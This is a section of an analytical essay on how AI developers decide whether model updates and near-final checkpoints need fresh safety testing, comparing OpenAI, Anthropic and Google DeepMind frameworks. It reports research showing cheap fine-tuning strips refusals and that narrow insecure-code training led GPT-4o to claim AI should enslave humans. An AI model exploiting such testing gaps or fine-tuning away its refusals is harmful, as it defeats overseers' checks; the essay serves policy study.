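3. It looks up the March result. The earlier model was well below High, so under footnote 6 the update ordinarily needs no additional measures.
4. If the company's staff disagree about any of this, they can take the case to the Safety Advisory Group.
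5. If the framework does not cover the update, the company can release it without running the Scalable Evaluations.
6. If the framework does cover it, the company runs them and gives the group a Capabilities Report. With a score of 38 per cent, the group could recommend no further action. With 52 per cent, it could conclude that the model is High or order a Deep Dive.
7. The company's leaders make the final decision. They publish the results if they consider the release a major one.

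This update would most likely stop at step 5. Each decision is reasonable given what the company knows, but nobody has measured the abilities of the May model.

Suppose that many of the warm, patient conversations used in training came from science tutors, and that they raised the model's true score to 38 per cent. In September another small update raises it to 52 per cent. If the company again assumes that little has changed since March, it will unknowingly release a model above its own limit. Footnote 6 does not clearly rule this out. It exempts descendants of a model "previously determined" to be below High, but it is unclear whether an exempted update can serve as the basis for the next exemption.

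### How to notice an unexpected gain

The rule on incremental updates is circular. Developers must test an update under the framework if it brings a large, unexpected gain in capability, but often only a test can reveal such a gain. Lack of evidence of a gain then counts in favour of exempting the update, even if no one has tested for one.

Developers also get evidence from testing updates on mathematics, science and programming to see whether the product has improved, and from staff who use new versions before customers do. A sudden jump in these results would suggest that capability had increased. This evidence is most useful when a dangerous skill improves along with general ability. It may not reveal a narrow improvement in, say, troubleshooting laboratory equipment.

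A simple way to break the circle is to run the Scalable Evaluations on every update with new weights, and to save the Deep Dives for updates whose results change or come close to a threshold. OpenAI wrote that it needs automated evaluations that suit more frequent releases, so cost is a weak argument for leaving out ordinary updates. The developer should compare each score with both the reference version's score and the danger threshold. A rise from 20 to 38 per cent would stay below the company's limit but cover more than half the distance to it.

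OpenAI may already run extra tests on many updates, since its framework does not prohibit them. But OpenAI commits to them only for covered models, and customers cannot tell from the framework whether a particular update had them.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, a day before it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not have a separate system card.

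A month later, OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave a fuller explanation. He said that GPT-4.1 did not introduce new ways of interacting with a model or surpass o3 in intelligence, and that it performed about as well as GPT-4o in OpenAI's standard safety evaluations. So OpenAI had tested the model but had not published a system card. It also began publishing safety results, including some for GPT-4.1, on a new web page.

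The explanation depends on which model OpenAI uses for comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, OpenAI reported 54.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 33.2 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 scored much higher than the model many customers were replacing, but lower than o3. For severe misuse, it makes sense to compare a new model with the most capable one the developer has already assessed. If o3 is safe enough to release, a model that is weaker in every relevant skill and has equally good safeguards probably is too.

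This reasoning does not apply to behaviour, because a less capable model can still flatter or mislead its users more than a stronger one does. Heidecke's comparison with GPT-4o is better evidence about behaviour, but it came a month after developers began building products with GPT-4.1. OpenAI's reply shows why a system card might repeat much of an earlier one, but it is a weaker reason for not publishing a short comparison on the day of release.

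### Updates to High and Critical models

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Footnote 6 could therefore apply to updates to any of its models. That changed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5's reasoning model and, as a precaution, treated it as High in biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company designated a model as Critical for the first time in September 2026, when it gave Astra that designation because of its cybersecurity abilities.

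Once a model has crossed a threshold in a category, the footnote no longer exempts its updates in that category, but an update may still not need a new evaluation. The general rule applies only to deployments that might reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A High model already has such a report, so the developer can assume that the updated model is also High and keep the same protections. This assumption is cautious about capability as long as the update has no plausible chance of reaching Critical.

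OpenAI is less cautious about safeguards. It writes that developers of a new deployment can often reuse existing ones, and that most deployments may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. Reuse works well for an external filter that the update doesn't change. But refusals are part of the model's behaviour, and any further training may change them. For example, an update that raises the number of successful jailbreaks from 2 in 100 to 9 in 100 increases the risk, even if it adds nothing to the model's knowledge.

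OpenAI's examples of covered deployments include increases in capability and changes in how people can use a model, but do not clearly include updates that weaken refusals. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. To get that evidence before an incident, somebody has to test the safeguards on the new version.

Distillation can give developers a reason to run a new evaluation. A small model distilled from a High model may fall well below the threshold, but a developer that wants to release it with fewer restrictions has to show that it is less dangerous. With a descendant of a harmless model, the developer has no such incentive, because it gains nothing by finding out that capability has increased.

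Critical models raise a further problem because there is no higher threshold for an update to reach. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the revision was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and linked to its post on the 2025 version. The revision was apparently unfinished, so OpenAI seems to have missed its expectation, although it strengthened its safeguards in the meantime.

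OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a stricter process. Models pass from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and then to external release. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at every stage, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. Footnote 6 will matter much less if OpenAI sends every new set of weights through this process. But if updates to a released model can start at the last stage, OpenAI will still have to decide which updates need tests.

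The 2023 framework assigned the evaluations to a dedicated Preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that it still exists.

### Fine-tuning a model in order to test it

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X in April 2025 that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because version 2 of the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. He was pleased overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

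His complaint concerns fine-tuning used for testing, which has a different purpose from fine-tuning for a product update. For an update, a developer trains the model to be friendlier, more accurate or better at programming, and then sells it. To draw out a dangerous ability, testers train a separate copy to be as good as possible at a task such as planning an attack, then measure what it can do and do not release it.

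The two documents support Adler's account of the change. In 2023 OpenAI promised to evaluate "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no protections in place. In 2025 it promised to test a version that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. The 2025 document mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. Its list of changes describes this as "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out capabilities, and does not mention that a requirement was removed.

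The nearest thing to a reply in the framework is OpenAI's statement that testers should match their methods to the access that attackers will have. Somebody who can only send requests to a model on OpenAI's computers cannot retrain it, so tests on a specially trained copy may overstate the danger. OpenAI did not give up special versions altogether, because making a version that rarely refuses may itself take extra training. It followed the rule on open weights in August 2025, when it fine-tuned a copy of its gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing the original.

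Adler had argued earlier that year, in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, that companies should test versions fine-tuned for dangerous tasks even when they plan to sell only the ordinary one. One argument for his position is that access can change after the test, since a thief who steals the weights can retrain them. A company that underestimates its model may also protect the weights less carefully. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires its stricter security controls only for models rated High.

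Testing a fine-tuned copy is also useful for future updates. In the notation used earlier, $s(w,e)$ is the score of a model with weights $w$ under elicitation method $e$, which may include extra training. Let $u$ be the training in a product update, so that the new weights are $w'=u(w)$. Testing the new version with method $e$ gives the same score as applying the update and then $e$ to the old version:

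$$s(w',e)=s(w,\,u\text{ followed by }e).$$

If testers have given the old version as much relevant training as the update will, their result also provides some evidence about the new version. If they used only prompts and tools, they have learned much less about what further training could bring out. Adler's proposal would give footnote 6 a firmer basis because the original result would already allow for some later fine-tuning. It would still leave some uncertainty, since the testers might choose the wrong training data or stop too early.

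### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February and replaced the test for "notably more capable" models with a publishing schedule. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all the models it offers publicly, with the results of capability and alignment evaluations. Alignment evaluations are behaviour evaluations that look for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving users.

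Even a small update with new weights must therefore go through the process eventually. Anthropic can still carry results forward, because it expects to analyse similar models together, but it must give "appropriate justification" for grouping them. OpenAI does not require this for the descendants in footnote 6. However, if Anthropic updated its models every ten weeks, it could release two or more updates between reports.

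Anthropic must analyse a significantly more capable public model without waiting for the next Risk Report. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in its most recent Risk Report. By version 3.4, in July 2026, it compared a new model with every model whose relevant risks it had publicly analysed, including in a system card. This avoids repeating the same analysis, but each time Anthropic analyses a more capable model, later models must be more capable still to require their own analysis.

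If an update to a model that only Anthropic's staff use significantly increases certain risks, the company has 30 days to publish an off-cycle analysis. For public models, the off-cycle requirement depends on capability, so if an update makes a model more deceptive but no more capable, the published analysis can wait for the next Risk Report. If Anthropic changes the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it has to record and report noteworthy changes, and it should try to ensure that lasting ones do not significantly increase the risk.

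Anthropic found it harder to rely on thresholds when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it concluded that the model could not fully automate a junior researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Because that promise used a named model as the reference point, Anthropic could apply it without deciding whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a disputed threshold.

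The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway. The trust can also request an outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It considers honesty about constraints better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That is a good reason to drop promises a company cannot keep, but outsiders could check a fourfold increase or a six-month deadline more easily than whether a model is "significantly more capable".

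### The three sets of rules compared

In February 2025, Google DeepMind also replaced its fixed evaluation intervals with regular evaluations of its most powerful models and of any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Under the September 2025 version of its safety framework, it assesses the risks of a new frontier model at its first external release, and those of a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It uses a set of early warning evaluations as an automated alarm, with thresholds low enough to alert the company before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

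| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trigger | More than twice the effective compute, or a major breakthrough | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Trigger for an update | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, including through an unexpected gain | The next Risk Report, or sooner if the model is significantly more capable | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
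| Measure | Automated tests, with Deep Dives on request | Capability and alignment evaluations, with similar models grouped | Early warning evaluations with alert thresholds |
| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group on unclear coverage, the chief executive on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's internal governance bodies, once a model reaches an alert threshold |
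| What the company publishes | Results for major deployments | Risk Reports every three to six months, system cards and off-cycle analyses | Model cards, and separate framework reports for some models |

Anthropic's schedule is the only one of the three that sets a deadline for reporting on every public model, regardless of how big the company thinks an update is. OpenAI and Google DeepMind first have to judge that something important may have changed, so they could fail to evaluate an update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable.

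All three companies also give most weight to capability when they decide whether an update needs early attention. OpenAI narrowed its framework further in 2025 by removing persuasion, which it now handles through other policies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument for this unconvincing. Flattery was never one of the framework's tracked categories. Even if the Safety Advisory Group had decided that the framework covered the chatbot company's May update, the required tests would have been about weapons, hacking and AI research. The company could have passed them all without checking whether its warmer model flattered people more.

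## When the tested checkpoint is not the released model

The chatbot company in the example tested the model it sold in March. But a developer that keeps training while its testers work will end up with weights that nobody has fully tested, so it has to carry results forward before it has released anything. OpenAI did this in December 2024 with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

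### The o1 release

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 as the successor to o1-preview. In the system card, OpenAI cited its commitment to iterative deployment, said that the base model was unchanged, and judged that "prior frontier testing results" applied to the version it released.

Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* reproduces a public exchange that began when the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that o1 did worse than o1-preview on many of OpenAI's own benchmarks. Patel suspected that OpenAI had quantized the model too heavily or cut its thinking time to make it more usable. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that OpenAI had run the evaluations required by its Preparedness Framework on an earlier checkpoint, which did "not follow instructions as well" as the released model. Roon called the released o1 better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way"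 and advised people to try it and mostly ignore the evaluations.

Another participant asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the document. Roon answered that progress was so fast that the company now had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness evaluations were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off their abilities.

I think this answer gets the direction of the error wrong. A company that wants to certify that a model is not dangerous most needs to avoid a score that is too low, which testing a weaker checkpoint can produce. If the score were only for advertising, the company would lose some publicity and nobody else would be harmed. The purpose Roon describes is therefore a reason to test the stronger version, or at least to allow for the difference.

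Mowshowitz had written a first draft about o1 before he realised that many of the figures described a different model. He complained that OpenAI had tested a substantially weaker model for dangerous capabilities and published the results under the name o1 without a clear warning. On 11 December he sent OpenAI a draft, asking which results reflected the released model and how the company would handle this in future. Two days later he had received no substantive reply. He had the same questions about o1 pro, a more powerful setting that OpenAI sold alongside the ordinary model.

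The unclear labelling misled careful readers. Patel took a weakness of the old checkpoint for a weakness of the product. Mowshowitz found METR's results "rather scary" and presumed they came from the final o1, but METR had tested an earlier checkpoint, not the released o1 or o1 pro. He also hoped that the American and British AI safety institutes had tested the released version. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes their joint test as taking place before deployment, which does not by itself establish whether the weights were final.

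These problems do not show that OpenAI was wrong to release o1. It had rated the model Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Under the framework then in force, the lowest rating that would have blocked release was High. Mowshowitz thought that o1 might deserve Medium in more categories but would have been surprised by a High, so even on his estimate the model was probably below the threshold. He worried that a later model with High capabilities would be rated Medium because of the same combination of an old checkpoint and weak elicitation.

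### How following instructions can raise a capability score

Better instruction following can raise a model's score on capability tests even if it adds no dangerous knowledge. Many of these tests are agentic, which means that the model has to work through a long task with tools. It must issue commands in the right format, keep to the rules of the task and submit its answer in the place the scoring program checks. A model with the knowledge to solve the problem can still fail at any of these steps.

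Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, the model gets the format right at each step with probability $p$, and it would solve the task with probability $k$ if format were never a problem. If a single format error ruins the attempt, and errors are independent, the expected score is

$$s = k\,p^{\,n}.$$

If $k=0.5$ and $n=30$, the model scores 20 per cent with $p=0.97$ and 37 per cent with $p=0.99$, even though its knowledge of the subject is the same in both cases. The formula exaggerates the effect, because real agents can often notice a failed command and try again. But a difference of two percentage points per step, which nobody would notice in conversation, can still matter a great deal over a long task.

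METR's results for o1 suggest that such failures were common. Mowshowitz reports that METR judged around 70 per cent of the failures it observed to be probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly, even after it had adapted its software to the model. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. If a hypothetical model succeeds at 40 tasks out of 100 and 70 per cent of its failures are spurious, then 42 of the 60 failures are weak evidence of its ability. Fixing half of those 42 would raise the score from 40 to 61 if the model then solved all the repaired tasks. That is a generous assumption, because it could still fail some of them for genuine reasons.

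This offers a defence of OpenAI, but its strength depends on how well the testers did their work. In the notation used earlier, $M(w)$ is the best score the testers obtain from weights $w$, and $C(w)$ is the best score anyone could obtain. Training a model to follow instructions may raise $M(w)$ a lot but $C(w)$ hardly at all, because a determined tester could have fixed the old checkpoint's formatting with better prompts, better software or a little extra training. If OpenAI had fully drawn out the earlier checkpoint's abilities, the checkpoint's poor instruction following would have made little difference, and the old result would have been a sound guide to the new model.

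Mowshowitz found the scores on a large part of the preparedness tests so unreasonably low that he would not have trusted them as an assessment even of the earlier checkpoint. Roon said that o1 scored below o1-preview because it followed instructions poorly. If so, the testers had not worked around the problem. His explanation reassured customers about the product, but it is also evidence that the safety tests underestimated the model's capabilities.

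### The Financial Times report

The practice got wider attention on 11 April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the newspaper's account, which concerned both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups, to eight people familiar with the matter. These people described tests that had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless" and thought this was the moment for more caution.

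The usual comparison is between six months for GPT-4 and a few days for o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April. It probably overstates the change. GPT-4's six months also included safety work, while the few days for o3 are how long particular testers had, and the whole evaluation may have taken longer. Automated tests had also become faster. Still, eight people with some knowledge of the process thought it had become worse, and a difference this large is hard to explain only by what the two figures measure.

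A former technical member of staff called it bad practice to test one version of a model and release another, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and pointed to the efficiency of its automated tests. Johannes Heidecke said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

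"Nearly identical" could mean that the two sets of weights differ very little on average, but such models may still behave differently in some situation that matters. It could also mean that the two versions get similar scores. That would be a better answer, but then OpenAI must have run at least some tests on both and could publish the results. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Roon's defense of the released o1, which was that it was noticeably better than the tested checkpoint. OpenAI might answer that o1 was an exception, or that the improvement was irrelevant to severe risks. Either could be true, but a customer can't tell from a general assurance about checkpoints.

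The report's second complaint was that OpenAI had promised to run misuse tests on specially fine-tuned versions of its models but had done so only for older, less capable ones. The Decoder notes that in the safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models. GPT-4o and o3-mini differ much more than two checkpoints of the same model do. Assessing safety requires an upper bound on what a model could do after such training, and a result for GPT-4o gives at best a lower bound for a stronger model.

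When a reporter for Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, OpenAI's spokesperson referred him to the updated Preparedness Framework. This reply addressed the rules, but the people who spoke to the newspaper had complained mainly about the time allowed for testing.

### What outside evaluators could conclude

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, so they may get an early version of a model and little time to test it. METR faced this before the full o1 existed, when it tested o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks involving autonomy and AI research. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities" because the models reasoned well, small changes to the surrounding software produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, though apparently not in the ten days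 METR had.

An evaluator in this position can report that it found nothing alarming, but it cannot rule out that another two weeks would have changed the result. Developers can rely on an outside test to warn them that a model has crossed a threshold only if the test would probably detect such a model. If evaluators routinely need weeks to get a new kind of model working properly, a test of a few days may give no warning whether the model is dangerous or harmless.

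METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. In April it published results for earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, and was again careful about what it concluded from them. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it had worked "in a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds. METR expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores.

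Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI had given METR less time to test o3 than o1. TechCrunch, which had reported the statement, later clarified that METR had not meant to suggest this, according to a repost, All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. METR's account therefore supports the claim that the testing time was short, but not the Financial Times' claim that it was getting shorter. The two claims are easy to confuse because they appeared within a week of each other.

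METR also concluded more generally that testing capabilities before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". Developers could cite this in favour of iterative deployment, since it implies that they must also manage risk after release. However, it does not justify skipping the test on the next version, because METR was describing the limits of a test it had run, and changing the weights does not make an incomplete result more complete.

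### A slow test of an early version or a quick test of the final one

If the release date is fixed, waiting for the final weights leaves testers less time to learn how to get the best out of the model. An evaluator might therefore prefer a month with an earlier checkpoint to three days with the final model, although the former employee's objection seems to imply that evaluators should always have the final one.

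A little algebra shows what the choice turns on. Let $w_0$ be the earlier checkpoint and $w_1$ the released model. Let $\delta = C(w_1)-C(w_0)$ be the capability added by the last part of training. A slow test misses the full capability of the version in front of it by $g_{\text{slow}}$, and a rushed test misses it by $g_{\text{rushed}}$. As an estimate of what the released model can do, the slow early test falls short by $\delta + g_{\text{slow}}$ and the rushed late test by $g_{\text{rushed}}$. The early test is therefore the better guide if

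$$\delta < g_{\text{rushed}} - g_{\text{slow}}.$$

Suppose a slow test of an early checkpoint underestimates that checkpoint's score by 5 points, while a rushed test of the released model underestimates its score by 20. The early test still gives the closer estimate of the released model's score as long as the remaining training adds fewer than 15 points.

METR's experience suggests that adapting software to a model can greatly improve its test results. METR's tailored software brought o1 to about the level of people with two hours for each task, and a significant part of that came from the first round of adaptation. Mowshowitz thought that o1 might plausibly reach four hours or more with further work. A late round of post-training would have to be quite effective to match those gains. I therefore find the case for early access strong for capability tests by outsiders.

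The inequality has three limits. First, only the developer can estimate $\delta$, so the evaluator must accept the developer's estimate or briefly test the final model too. Second, the inequality assumes that the evaluator must choose between the two tests, but that is true only because of the release date, which the developer sets. Third, and most important, it covers only capability. Late post-training tends to adjust refusals and habits such as flattery, and a month of testing the old checkpoint will not reveal that the last week of training made the model more willing to help with a dangerous request. Tests of behaviour and safeguards should therefore be run on the final model, and many of them are automated and quick.

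Early access also gives the developer more time to respond to problems, an advantage the formula leaves out. If evaluators find a serious problem a month before release, the developer can still address it in training, but if they find it three days before, the developer can only delay the release, add a filter, or release the model as it is.

### Near-final versions, proxies and addenda

Since o1, OpenAI has been more explicit about what it tested. The *o3 mini system card*, from January 2025, lists the tested checkpoints by name under "Scope of testing", including a near-final one. OpenAI again cites its commitment to iterative deployment, and warns that exact results for the model in use may vary with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors.

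The list is an improvement because readers who know that a result comes from a near-final checkpoint won't mistake it for a measurement of the product. The warning that results "may vary" is less useful because it gives no size or direction for the variation, so it is compatible with any result. A hospital could use a statement that the final model's scores were within two points of the checkpoint's.

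OpenAI has also relied on one configuration's results for another. It did so for GPT-5's "pro" setting, and again in 2026, when it used GPT-5.5's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, this time with stated exceptions. The exceptions matter because extra computation affects some results more than others. It raised o3-pro's technical scores above o3's, so an ordinary setting's score on a hard technical task may well be too low for the pro version. There is less reason to expect a large change in how often the model produces hateful text, for example. To name exceptions, a developer has to consider each kind of test separately, and outsiders can then dispute particular choices.

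For GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming, OpenAI published an addendum to the earlier system card instead of a new one. This avoids repetition and directs attention to what the specialisation might have changed, but readers have to combine two documents about two models. Where the addendum has no new figure, readers may assume that the old one still holds, but the developer may have either concluded that it does or not checked.

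| What the developer reports | Example | What has to be true for the result to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on a near-final checkpoint | o3-mini | The last stage of training changed little that the test measures |
| Tests on another setting of the same weights | GPT-5 pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | Extra computation does not materially change the result |
| New tests for a variant, added to an earlier card | GPT-5.2-Codex | Specialised training left the untested properties alone |

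The comparison figures in a system card can also change. Developers usually present a new model's scores next to those of an older model, which may have changed since its own release, as with the o3 figures in the GPT-5 system card. The older model's current version is the right comparison for a customer deciding whether to switch today, but a poor one for tracking safety over time.

Suppose the chatbot company finds flattery in 5 per cent of conversations with its March model. Later updates raise this to 9 per cent, but nobody measures the increase at the time. In the autumn the company releases a successor, tests it alongside the current version of the old model, and reports that flattery has fallen from 9 per cent to 8. Although the report is accurate, the new model flatters people more than the version the company fully evaluated in March. To notice this, a reader would need the March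 figure from the same test and would have to know which weights produced each of the three numbers.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use the two copies of OpenAI's o1 system card (S1, S2). The researcher noted that a tool barred the card and asked you to confirm that it may be used, and I saw no confirmation. The section's account of the card comes from your brief and Mowshowitz's post, so it lacks the full split of tests between the near-final checkpoint and the December 5 release. I can add it if you confirm. I also found nothing in the pages on the latest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cards or on how long METR had o3. The GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5 Pro passages are based on your brief and general knowledge and need a source check. The GPT-4.5 access detail comes from the researcher's note.

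## How much small training changes alter capabilities and behaviour

OpenAI called the checkpoints it tested nearly identical to the models it released. The case against re-testing every update rests on a similar premise, that most updates change a model only a little. Researchers have tested this premise by giving models a little extra training and comparing results before and after.

### Capability gains from cheap training

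Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for what different kinds of post-training add. They call it the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computation $C$, apply the improvement and record the new score. Then estimate $C'$, the computation that would have been necessary to reach the same score without the improvement. The gain is

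$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of the computation used in pre-training. Afterwards Toolformer outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20 times. On a set of question-answering tests, the best available comparison was a model trained with seven times as much computation, so the estimated gain is only given as more than seven times.

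Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training. These figures are now dated, and they were always rough, as Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also very uneven. InstructGPT had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. The choice of training data seems to matter far more than the length of training. A fine-tune using a thousandth of the original computation could pass Anthropic's old fourfold trigger several times over in one subject without improving the model in another.

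Newer evidence comes from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length. In August 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applied the same measure to OpenAI's o1. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much pre-training computation would have been needed to match o1. The estimate was about 9 times that of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and around 10 times across three benchmarks. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the computation used for training.

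That estimate assumes that o1 grew out of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed, and the curve is based on few data points. It also combines the effect of training with the effect of o1 thinking for longer when it answers. Epoch AI tried to separate these effects using two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The model's average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, so this was not a small amount of training. However, the base model stayed the same, so a company required to repeat safety tests only for a new base model would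 not have had to run any.

The rewards covered mathematics, programming and logic, but the resulting model also did well on graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry. Epoch AI found similarly broad gains, with reasoning models outperforming their non-reasoning counterparts on all but about a tenth of the benchmarks it compared. A developer that trains a model to be better at mathematics therefore can't assume that the model's score on laboratory planning will stay the same.

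These results all come from training meant to make models more capable, so they are much weaker evidence about an update like the chatbot company's, which aimed at a warmer tone. They don't suggest that training for tone would multiply the model's scientific ability, but they do show that a low training cost isn't enough to rule it out.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

The evidence that a little training can damage safety behaviour is more direct. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned both GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that got the worst rating before and after fine-tuning.

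| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant, none of them harmful | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The training in the first row cost less than 20 cents. It is mainly a concern with malicious customers, since no developer would deliberately put those examples into an update. The last two rows are closer to a product update, because Alpaca and Dolly are popular training sets for making a model more useful. A single pass through either weakened refusals in both models. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training to be helpful conflicts with training to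 refuse. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, generally weakened refusals more.

These models are old, and later work has complicated the result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts. The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start, one of the smaller ones was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. Testing after one pass could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from testing after five.

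The usual way of measuring safety can count incoherent replies as unsafe. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information. Llama Guard, an automatic judge, rated many of these useless replies as unsafe. Some reported losses of safety may therefore be losses of coherence, a different problem that is usually easier to notice.

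The language of the test can affect safety results as much as the choice of judge. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese after researchers trained it on harmless Portuguese text. But Gemma models trained in languages other than English generally complied less often with adversarial prompts in English than before, so a developer that repeated only its English tests would have recorded an improvement.

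Developers can repair some of the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety. *SafeGene* (2026), which covers five model families and four training tasks, reports that ordinary fine-tuning often made attacks more successful. Adding a reusable set of safety weights lowered the average attack success rate by 11.5 percentage points, to 28.4 per cent.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

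Refusals are an obvious thing to re-test, but few people would have thought to look for the change that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole, without a warning. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

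When asked ordinary open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazi ideology, recommended illegal acts or asserted that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues had not expected this effect, which they named emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original GPT-4o. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time.

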